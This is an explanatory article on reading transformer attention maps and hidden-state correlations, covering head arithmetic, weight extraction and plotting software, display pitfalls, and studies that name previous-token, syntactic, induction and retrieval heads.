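# Attention maps and hidden-state correlations in transformers: how to read them and what they cannot show

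## What an attention head computes and what a map of it shows

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, usually pieces of text, using attention, an operation that mixes information between positions in the sequence. Most large language models are transformers or close relatives of them. For each position, attention produces a set of weights over the positions it can draw on. An attention map is a plot of these weights, recorded while the model processes one input. Researchers also record the vectors a model holds after each layer and measure how similar the vectors of different layers are, which gives hidden-state correlations. Both are easy to plot, and people often read the plots as pictures of how a model reached its answer. How well attention maps support that reading depends on the arithmetic inside a single attention head.

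### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies one position, and the model looks up a starting vector for it, called the embedding. The model then keeps a running sum of vectors at each position, and each layer adds its output to that sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. The hidden state is the vector in the residual stream at one position after a given layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in many studies in this field, has 12 layers, and its successor GPT-3 has 96.

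Each layer has two parts. The attention block contains several attention heads that run in parallel (12 per layer in GPT-2 small), and each head copies transformed information from some positions to others. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, applied this second block "to each position separately and identically", and later models have kept to that. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

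$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} \text{Attn}_i^{l,h} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

where the sum runs over the heads of the layer and $x_i^{\text{mid},l}$ is the vector once the attention block has added its output. The formula leaves out the normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block.

Models that generate text also have a causal mask, which stops a position from using anything that comes after it. The mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are exactly zero and the attention map has one empty triangle. Encoder models such as BERT have no causal mask, so every position can draw on every other.

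### One head, step by step

To update position $i$, a head multiplies the hidden state there by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector. It also multiplies the hidden state at each permitted source position $j$ by a second matrix, $W_K$, to get a key vector. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well the two match. The head divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues scaled the dot products because they suspected that very large ones would push the next step into a region where training hardly makes progress. Their keys had 64 entries, so they divided by 8.

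The next step is the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. These results are the attention weights. With a third matrix, $W_V$, the head computes a value vector from each source position, multiplies it by that position's weight and adds up the products. A last matrix, $W_O$, projects the sum back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds it to the stream at position $i$. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the central part for all positions at once:

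$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For reading maps, it helps more to write out the contribution of one head to one position:

$$\text{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the weight $a_{ij}$. They form the QK circuit, which determines which positions get large weights. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear only outside the weight and form the OV circuit, which determines what the head passes on. Replacing the OV matrices with entirely different ones would leave this head's map for the same input unchanged, but it would change the hidden states in every later layer.

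Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, save all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In the simplified transformers they studied, which have no feed-forward blocks, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinear part of attention is computing the weights.

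The separation also limits what a head can do. Per unit of attention weight, a source position makes the same contribution to every position that attends to it. Elhage and colleagues found small models in which one head raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the output of its OV circuit does not depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

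### Three source tokens

Take a head that is updating one position and has three sources to draw on, with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. (With 64-entry keys, the raw dot products would be 16, 8 and 0.)

| Source | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| Second token | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| Third token | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The map records only those three weights for this position. The original scores can't be recovered from them, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so 12, 11 and 10 would have produced the same row. The third token, with a score of 0, still gets 9 per cent because a softmax never gives a permitted position a weight of exactly zero. Since the weights must sum to one, a token can gain weight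 just because the others scored lower.

If the three tokens have value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted sum is (0.755, 0.335). Swapping the first two tokens' value vectors changes the sum to (0.335, 0.755) but leaves the attention map unchanged. A token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the sum, whatever its weight. This matters for attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of weight regardless of their content.

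### Why researchers took to the maps

The attraction of attention maps has a sound basis in the architecture. During a single pass through a standard transformer, attention is the only route by which one position can directly affect another, because the feed-forward blocks, the embedding and the normalisation each work on one position at a time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) draws the same division between feed-forward blocks, which process each position independently, and heads, which take in the states at the current and all preceding positions. A head can also connect any two permitted positions in one step, whereas in a recurrent network, an older design that processes a text in order, information from a distant word has to survive every step in between.

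Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of the design, and they printed example maps in which individual heads seemed to follow sentence structure. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied such maps in GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers of 12 heads produce 144 maps for every input. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, contrast the opaque internal states of recurrent networks with attention weights, which form an explicit token-to-token table.

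The near-zero weights in that table are the most informative. If no head in a layer gives position $j$ any appreciable weight when updating position $i$, then little information can have passed directly from $j$ to $i$ in that layer. A large weight shows only that information could have passed.

Some recent models, including Qwen3.5, Falcon-H1 and Jamba, have a second route for moving information between tokens. These hybrids combine attention with recurrent blocks that carry a fixed-size state along the sequence. According to Raschka's *hybrid attention*, Qwen uses three recurrent layers for every attention layer. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers kept only attention's memory of the context, short-range processing still worked, but the model lost the language, persona and tone it was supposed to use. When they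 kept only the recurrent state, exact retrieval fell to zero. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers also compute the query that the attention layers use for retrieval. Even a full set of attention maps from a hybrid therefore leaves out the recurrent route, so it is no longer safe to conclude from an empty cell that no information passed between two tokens.

### What the map leaves out

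In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) conclude that attention indicates where information may travel, but not always what the information is, how the model transforms it or whether the prediction needed it. The formula for a head explains why the map may not show what the information is, since the map is computed without the value vectors or the output projection.

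An attention map also doesn't show why a head assigns the weights it does. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". Their earlier analysis had traced the answer to attention from the last token back to "Sally". They did not consider this a useful explanation, because it left out why the model attended to that token rather than another. A map of the responsible heads would have a bright cell for that pair of tokens but would not explain why the model attended there.

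An attention map does not show the feed-forward blocks, which make up much of the model. In the encoder that Vaswani and colleagues describe, each layer's feed-forward block has about twice as many weights as its attention block. The feed-forward block can immediately transform whatever a head in the same layer delivers to a position.

The labels on a map are the input tokens, but from the second layer on, a head operates on hidden states to which earlier heads have already added information from other positions, so the labels alone may not show what the head is responding to. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a" in a passage about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied Zambia-related features (directions in the model's internal space that stand for recognisable properties) from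 the name of a Zambian charity to the position of the "a", and the later head was responding to those features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

Every component adds to the residual stream, so Ferrando and colleagues can write the model's scores for the next token as a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the embedding. GPT-2 small has 157 such terms. An attention map shows the mixing weights inside one head's term. It doesn't show how large that term is, whether another term cancels it, or what the head changes indirectly by altering the input to later layers.

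### What kind of evidence a map is

An attention map is observational evidence because it comes from recording a model as it runs, without changing anything inside it. An intervention changes an internal quantity to see how the output changes, for example by removing a head's contribution (ablation) or swapping in a state from another run (activation patching). In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) base this distinction on computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above.

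Their running example is a model that refuses some requests. If the activations in a layer predict its refusals, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusals. Similarly, if a head puts most of its weight on "not" whenever a classifier labels a review negative, a different head may still be responsible for the label.

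A map can also look like a good explanation without being one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it looks reasonable to people, and faithful if it reflects what the model's output actually depended on. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which can be tested by, for example, erasing those parts, and they regard faithfulness as a matter of degree.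 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models.

Attention maps are macroscopic in the sense that they describe a model at the level of positions, heads and layers, and leave out the features moved and their effect on the output. Temperature and pressure also leave out detail, ignoring the individual molecules of a gas, yet they allow good predictions. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) looks for similarly coarse quantities in language models that keep what matters for prediction. Attention weights, however, are coarse because they are only the part of the computation that fits in a table with one row and one column per token, and the attention formula does not guarantee that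 the rest can be ignored.

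## Extracting and plotting attention maps

A researcher needs a model with downloadable parameters to draw an attention map, because commercial chatbots return text and not attention weights. GPT-2 small is a convenient first model because it runs on a laptop and has only 144 heads. Its patterns may not carry over to larger models, so a claim about a larger model needs maps from that model.

### Getting the weights out

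Most researchers run open models through Hugging Face's Transformers library. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the library has several implementations of attention that perform the same computation but handle memory differently. The basic one, "eager", builds the whole matrix of attention weights in memory. FlashAttention 2 and 3 work in blocks small enough to fit in the processor's fast memory, without ever holding the whole matrix at once. The default, SDPA (scaled dot product attention), is a PyTorch function that picks the fastest method for the hardware.

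The fast versions gain their speed by not storing the matrix that a map shows. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a library for reading and changing the internals of language models, and notes that reading attention weights requires the slower eager version. In *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a user of the speech recogniser Whisper ran into the same limit when trying to get both faster attention and word-level timestamps. Asking for timestamps makes the software request the attention weights, which SDPA and FlashAttention did not return.

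The usual remedy is to load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` and `output_attentions=True`. Hugging Face also lets users switch implementation without reloading the model, so a researcher can generate a long answer with fast attention, switch to eager, and pass the finished text through once to record the weights. With a causal mask, these weights match those from generation apart from rounding, because later text doesn't affect the weights at earlier positions.

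Users can also register their own attention function that returns the weights as a second output. Hugging Face warns that the library skips the causal mask unless users also register a matching mask function. The map may then have nonzero weights in the triangle that should be empty.

FlexAttention, a PyTorch function for custom attention patterns, does not return the weights either. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention* (2024), it returns the attention output and, on request, the largest score in each row and the row's log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the total that the softmax divides by. Anyone who has also saved the queries and keys can work out a single weight from the log-sum-exp $L_i$ and the score $s_{ij}$:

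$$a_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij} - L_i), \qquad L_i = \log \sum_k \exp(s_{ik})$$

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, $L_i$ is 2.408 and the first weight is exp(2 − 2.408), or 0.665, the same as an ordinary softmax gives. Computing weights from $L_i$ lets you inspect a few rows of the attention map for a very long input without storing the rest.

Storage is the other constraint. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and an input of 4,096 tokens, at two bytes a weight, the full set of maps takes

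$$32 \times 32 \times 4{,}096^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 34 \text{ gigabytes}$$

or about a gigabyte per layer. In a model with a causal mask, nearly half of that is the empty triangle. The cost grows with the square of the length, so 100 tokens need only 20 megabytes, whereas 131,072 tokens would need about 35 terabytes. Many claims concern just the last row, which holds the weights behind the prediction of the next token. Keeping only that row for every head takes 8 megabytes at 4,096 tokens.

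Recorded weights can be wrong without any error message. Dumas reports that version 4.54 of the Transformers library changed the output format of Qwen and Llama layers, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The nnterp library therefore runs checks when it loads a model, including whether each row of attention weights sums to one. nnterp usually reads the weights after dropout, which sets random weights to zero during training, so the model has to be in evaluation mode, where dropout is off.

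TransformerLens, an older library for the same kind of work, is also actively maintained. Before version 3.0, its developers rewrote every supported architecture inside the library. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes any divergence from the Hugging Face original as a latent source of bugs. The new version, released in April 2026, wraps the original model instead. It supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, though support for hybrids with recurrent blocks is still rough. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists separate access points for the scores before the softmax and the attention weights after it. The scores are worth saving because you can't recover them from the attention weights.

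### Choosing inputs and a comparison

A map from one sentence shows how a head treated that sentence, and heads differ in how far this generalises. Vig and Belinkov drew maps of individual sentences but computed their statistics over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They scored each head from 0 to 1 by how much its attention weights vary between inputs. A head that attends to the previous token scored 0.004, so almost any sentence would give the same map. Maps from a head with a high score may look very different from one sentence to the next.

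A map also needs a comparison input, ideally one that differs in a single respect and has the same number of tokens. In the *HeadVis* example, replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" showed that the head's attention depended on the country. Without a comparison, a bright cell could equally be due to the token's position or to an attention sink.

The software may alter the input before the model processes it. By default, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* puts a start token before the text, even for models trained without one. GPT-2's own tokenizer adds none. The same sentence can therefore give two different maps of GPT-2, because the first position, which often receives a large share of the attention, holds the start token in one map and the first word in the other.

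### Choosing a view

The best-known plotting tool is BertViz, described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019). It extends a 2017 tool by Llion Jones that overlaid the heads of one layer. BertViz keeps that display as its head view and adds two others.

The head view prints the tokens in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Colour identifies the head, and a heavier line means a larger weight. This view is for studying one head, or a few heads of the same layer, on a short text.

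The model view is a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. The thumbnails show only the coarse shape of each pattern, and clicking on one enlarges it to show the tokens. In GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov could pick out heads in the first layer that attend to the current position, others that attend to the first token, and deeper heads with a few sharp lines. The view helps you decide which heads to examine more closely.

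The neuron view shows how an attention weight arises by displaying a query, a key and their elementwise product. The entries of this product sum to the dot product, so the view shows which ones raise the score. For a head that attends to items in lists, Vig and Belinkov identified entries that raised the weight on list items and another that helped direct attention to the first token. The view does not show what property of the text each entry represents.

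The latest release of BertViz listed on PyPI is 1.4.1. According to its page there, the tool is designed for shorter inputs, and its neuron view works only with modified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The page also includes a warning that attention weights do not necessarily explain predictions. The code had last changed in August 2023, according to the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms in spring 2025. BertViz's sample code requests the attention weights but leaves the attention implementation at its default, so with a current version of the Transformers library it is safest to add the eager setting. TransformerLens users can plot all heads of a layer with the CircuitsVis library, as in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*.

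All the BertViz views show one input at a time. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how a head behaves across many inputs by plotting its queries and keys instead of its attention weights. It computes a query and a key for every token in a collection of sentences, then projects them all onto one scatterplot using a standard dimension-reduction method (t-SNE, UMAP or PCA). A query that lies near a key tends to have a large dot product with it, so the clusters suggest which kinds of token attend to which. Applied to a vision transformer, the method also revealed heads that group image patches by hue and brightness.

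Queries and keys sometimes form two separate clouds, which makes the plot hard to read. Yeh and colleagues dealt with this by adding the same vector $v$ to every key, which changes all of a query's scores by the same amount:

$$\langle q, k_j + v\rangle = \langle q, k_j\rangle + \langle q, v\rangle$$

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax weights, so the clouds can move together without changing the model's behaviour. Distance is still only an approximate guide, because a dot product also depends on the lengths of the two vectors. Neighbouring points may also come from different sentences, in which case neither token could have attended to the other. Like ordinary attention maps, the plot omits the value vectors.

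Other tools, such as the LM Transparency Tool, connect heads across layers. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy et al., 2026) automates the search for patterns.

### What averaging hides

Averaging attention maps across heads leaves far fewer than the hundreds a model may produce, but some software does this by default. PyTorch's `MultiheadAttention` returns weights averaged across heads unless the user sets `average_attn_weights` to `False`. The averaged rows still sum to one, so checking row sums does not reveal accidental averaging.

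Suppose one head divides its attention between two tokens as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which describes neither head. Two heads that each attend equally to both tokens would have the same average, so the averaged map can't show whether the heads specialise.

The average does not correspond to anything the model computes, either. Write $M^h$ for the product of head $h$'s value and output matrices, $H$ for the number of heads, and $\bar a_{ij}$ for the average weight. The attention block's output at position $i$ is

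$$\sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h\, x_j M^h$$

and this would equal $H \sum_j \bar a_{ij}\, x_j M$ for any set of weights only if every head had the same matrix $M$. In practice, each head transforms what it copies in its own way, so it matters which head the weight belongs to.

The blog post *X-raying a Transformer Forward Pass* sums the attention weights over all layers and heads of a small Qwen model. It compares a prompt about Paris, which the model continued correctly, with one about Myanmar, for which the model named the former capital, Yangon. The last token had 9 "active positions" in the first run and 14 in the second. These counts are the lengths of the inputs, because the last token can attend to every position and a softmax gives each one some weight. The post nevertheless concludes from these and similar figures that attention had gone to the wrong context. The author also listed in advance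 which positions the model should attend to. For the second prompt, the list left out the word "Myanmar", so attention to that word counted as a sign of error.

Two prompts that differed only in the country would have been a better comparison. In a follow-up with 80 pairs of prompts and a larger model, the same author analyzed each layer separately. Attention differed most between correct and wrong runs around layer 5 for capital cities and around layer 13 for science facts. Summing over layers would have hidden this contrast.

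### Colour, scaling and dropped tokens

The same weights can look very different depending on the colour scale. The table below gives the brightness of three cells from one row, as a percentage of full brightness. The logarithmic scale runs from 0.0001 to 1, and the row's largest weight is 0.57.

| Weight | Linear scale, 0 to 1 | Linear scale, 0 to row maximum | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
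| 0.57 | 57 | 100 | 94 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 3.5 | 58 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 25 |

On either linear scale, the second and third cells look blank. On the logarithmic scale, a cell with a thousandth of the attention appears at a quarter of full brightness, and a casual reader could mistake it for a meaningful link. A linear scale is better for showing where most of the attention goes, and a logarithmic scale is better for checking whether a weight is really close to zero. The logarithmic scale needs a lower limit because masked cells are exactly zero.

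Scaling each row to its own maximum makes faint rows legible, but it also makes weak attention look strong. If a position spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, every cell in its row has a weight of 0.01 but appears at full brightness. With one scale for the whole map, equal colours mean equal weights, but a causal mask makes the top corner bright whatever the text, because early positions have fewer tokens to attend to. The weights average 0.5 for the second position and 0.01 for the hundredth.

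An attention map for 4,096 tokens has 16.8 million cells, about twice the number of pixels on a 4K screen, so the plotting software has to merge cells to show the whole map. Taking the maximum of each group preserves isolated bright cells, while taking the mean blurs them.

Many authors also drop special tokens or the first position. Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to the first token because it received 57 per cent of all attention on average, and over 97 per cent in some heads. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one can be misleading. Dropping the first token from a row of (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) and rescaling gives (0.67, 0.33), so a token with 2 per cent of the attention appears to have two-thirds of it. Vig and Belinkov rescaled the weights when they measured how spread out the attention was, but skipped any position where more than 90 per cent of the attention went to the first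 token.

Deleting the attention weights on the first token inside the model, rather than only in the plot, is an intervention because it changes the model's output. Sample code in nnterp's *Advanced Features* does this by setting those weights to zero and rescaling the rest while the model is running. In a model with a causal mask, the first position needs an exception because it can attend only to itself, so rescaling its row would mean dividing zero by zero.

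### What to publish with a map

*Visualizing and Explaining Language Models* (Braşoveanu and Andonie, 2022), a survey of plots for language models, criticises charts from a popular explanation library for lacking a legend that explains their values, and argues that visualisations should be self-explanatory. An attention map needs a good deal of accompanying text to meet that standard. Vig and Belinkov set a useful example in their study by stating most of the choices that affect their figures.

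| Detail | What Vig and Belinkov report |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads |
| Software | The pytorch-pretrained-BERT implementation |
| Inputs | English Wikipedia, which was not in the model's training data; 10,000 sentences for the statistics |
| Head | Layer and head number for each example |
| Dropped tokens | The first token of each sentence, with the reason |
| Split words | Each piece of a word gets the grammatical label of the whole word |
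| Colour | A note that scales differ between the heatmaps for different parts of speech |

With current software, a caption should add the library version, the attention implementation and whether the software inserted a start token. It should also state which axis shows the attending tokens, whether the weights come from one head or an average, and what the comparison input was.

Authors should also explain how they chose the head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 maps for every input. If one head in 200 shows a striking pattern by chance, about five of these maps will show one. A reader who sees only the best map can't tell how many others the author passed over, or whether the pattern recurred on new inputs.

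The attention weights are worth publishing too, so that anyone can redraw the figure on a different scale. One head's map of a 4,096-token input takes 34 megabytes, and a single row takes only 8 kilobytes.

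## Naming a head from its attention pattern

When several maps of one head show the same shape, researchers often name the head after it, as in "previous-token head". To check the name, they score the head by averaging its weights, over many inputs, in the cells that should be bright if the name is right. They then score every other head in the model the same way. The score needs a baseline, because a head can score fairly well without doing what its name describes.

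### Previous-token heads

A head that attends to the token just before the current one produces a bright line next to the main diagonal. For an input of $n$ tokens, its score is the average weight along that line:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,\,i-1}$$

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues computed this score on ordinary text in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). With a causal mask, a head that spread its attention evenly over a 128-token text would score about 0.035, so a score above 0.5 is hard to get by accident.

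Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, recorded attention maps from the 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put, on average, more than half of their attention on the previous token. Another five put more than half on the next token, which is possible in BERT because it has no causal mask.

### Syntactic heads

Naming a head after a grammatical relation is a stronger claim than naming it after a position. Clark and colleagues tested such grammatical names using dependency grammar, which links each word to the word it depends on. For example, "the" depends on "cat" in "the cat", and a direct object depends on its verb. A syntactic head has no fixed shape on a map because its bright cells change position from sentence to sentence. A head for direct objects has one bright cell in each object's row, in the column of the verb.

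The researchers treated each head as a classifier that needed no training. Its prediction for a given word was the other word that received the most attention. They checked the predictions against hand-annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, in both directions (from a word to the one it depends on, and back). The baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, using the distance that worked best for each grammatical relation.

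| Relation | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Best fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | Layer 8, head 11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | Layer 8, head 10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | Layer 9, head 6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Particle and verb ("give up") | Layer 6, head 7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Noun modifying a noun | Layer 4, head 10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations | Layer 7, head 6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

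The highest accuracy in the table, 99.1 per cent for particles, is one of the less impressive results, since always picking the word just before the particle is right 91.4 per cent of the time. For nouns that modify nouns, the best head is practically no better than a rule that picks the word at a fixed distance. The direct-object head beats its fixed-distance rule by 47 points, so distance alone can't explain its accuracy.

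Clark and colleagues also found a head that links mentions of the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69 per cent for a system of hand-written rules.

They did not conclude that any single head captures sentence structure as a whole. A small classifier they trained on the maps of all the heads together linked 61 per cent of words correctly, and 77 per cent when it also had word vectors. With word vectors and maps from a BERT whose layers had random weights, the figure was only 30 per cent. Training had evidently put grammatical information into the maps, but it was spread over many heads.

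These results come from BERT, an early encoder. Clark and colleagues wanted to find out what it had learned about language, not to explain its predictions. Researchers who have named heads since then have mostly studied models that generate text, and they often remove the named heads to see whether performance drops.

### Induction heads

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the model has to complete a second "Aunt" with the name that followed the first. An induction head does this by attending from the current token to the token that followed an earlier copy of it, and raising that token's probability. It relies on a head in an earlier layer to mark each position with the token before it, which is why Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models.

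"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by two properties, measured on repeated sequences of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, which means the head attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. The second is copying, which means the head's output raises the model's score for the token it attends to. Random tokens are important because in ordinary text a head might attend to "Sally" simply because names often follow "Aunt".

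If a block of $p$ random tokens appears twice, an induction head's map has a bright stripe parallel to the main diagonal and $p-1$ cells away from it. In this simple case, the prefix-matching score is the average weight along the stripe:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=p+1}^{2p} a_{i,\,i-p+1}$$

With a block of 25 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03. Olsson and colleagues used four copies of a 25-token block and put a start token in front. Without the start token, some heads that did prefix matching on real text got abnormally low scores, so whether the software adds that token by default can change which heads get the name.

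Researchers scored heads in 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in Llama-3-8B, a later model, about 3 per cent of the 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98.

The 2024 study used only the prefix-matching score, on the grounds that high values are specific to induction heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) did the same, but described the score as a behavioural proxy and acknowledged that, in principle, researchers should show copying as well. A head can score high on one property and low on the other because prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit, which the attention map does not show. In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues describe one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and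 a copying score of 0.89 (on a scale from −1 to 1), and another with scores of 0.85 and 0.20. From the maps alone, the second would seem the better induction head, although it is much worse at copying.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that fetch a fact from a long text. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a researcher hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. A head copies a needle token if, when the model writes that token, the head's largest weight is on the same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

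$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

so a head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. On a map, such a head has a short diagonal streak where the rows of the answer meet the columns of the needle. An induction head can produce the same streak once the model has started to repeat the needle, so one head may earn both names.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model on four model families (Llama 2, Yi, Qwen 1.5 and Mistral), varying the length of the text and the position of the needle. They called any head with an average score above 0.1 a retrieval head. Between 3 and 6 per cent of heads met this threshold, while 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced every model's test score to below 50 per cent, whereas removing 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

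The score ignores the size of the largest weight. A head with a weight of 0.50 on the first token and 0.45 on the correct needle token gets no credit for that step, while a head whose largest weight is only 0.05 gets full credit if that weight is on the correct token. The score also counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can therefore miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it.

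*Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) defines the retrieval score differently, as the total attention from the last token of the prompt to the passages useful for the next step. A head could score well on this measure without copying any words, so two papers that both report "retrieval heads" may be describing different heads.

### Retrieval heads for images

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, extended the idea to models that take both images and text. They gave a model a picture and a description of one object in it, and asked for the coordinates of a box around the object. They scored each head by its total attention from each output token to the part of the image inside the correct box, averaged over output tokens and pictures. A high-scoring head's attention map shows a bright patch over the object.

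The researchers compared eight ways of computing the score. For each one, they removed the 20 highest-scoring heads and measured how much accuracy fell. The results depended most on which tokens the attention was measured from. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the 20 heads that attended most strongly to the object from the output tokens cut accuracy from 91 to 20 per cent. When the researchers ranked heads by attention from the question tokens instead, removing the top 20 left accuracy at 51 per cent. Both rankings select heads that attend to the right object, but the model depended much more on the heads from the first ranking.

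In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the top 20 of 784 heads cut accuracy on RefCOCO, a standard test of locating described objects in images, from 86.2 to 7.5 per cent. The model still wrote correctly formatted boxes but put them in the wrong place. Removing 20 random heads left accuracy at 86.1 per cent. Removing the top 20 heads also caused large drops in all ten other models the researchers tested.

The scores were small. In the four models that Park and colleagues studied most closely, no more than 4 per cent of heads averaged above 0.005. Park and colleagues identified the important heads by their rank among all heads, and someone looking for bright patches could have missed them. The researchers note that their method mainly shows where the visual evidence comes from and does not settle what information the heads take from there.

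### Mining 72 million maps

All these scores start from a pattern the researcher already has in mind, but Katzy et al. let software find the patterns. They studied StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters and between 720 and 1,920 heads, as it completed Java programs. They treated each attention map as a 256-by-256 greyscale image and trained a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, on 72 million of these images. Training took less than 100 GPU hours.

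Katzy et al. trained an autoencoder to reconstruct half of each attention map from the other half. This worked only after they put the weights on a logarithmic scale, because a few tokens receive most of the attention. An autoencoder trained on one StarCoder2 model also worked on the other two, with a modest increase in error.

Katzy et al. then collected maps from 11 tasks, such as completing a variable name, an operator or the end of a line. For each head, they grouped similar maps into clusters. Some clusters had familiar shapes, such as diagonals and vertical lines. Others had square blocks that the researchers had not seen described before and that disappeared when the input was random tokens. They say one cluster, with a bright band near the diagonal, resembles an induction head. A head that simply attends to recent tokens could produce the same band, so the prefix-matching score would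 be a better test.

A classifier built from decision trees then predicted whether each completion was correct, using only the cluster that each head's attention map belonged to. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The classifier reached 55 to 60 per cent on several tasks, including variable names and text strings, and just over 70 per cent for line endings in the largest model.

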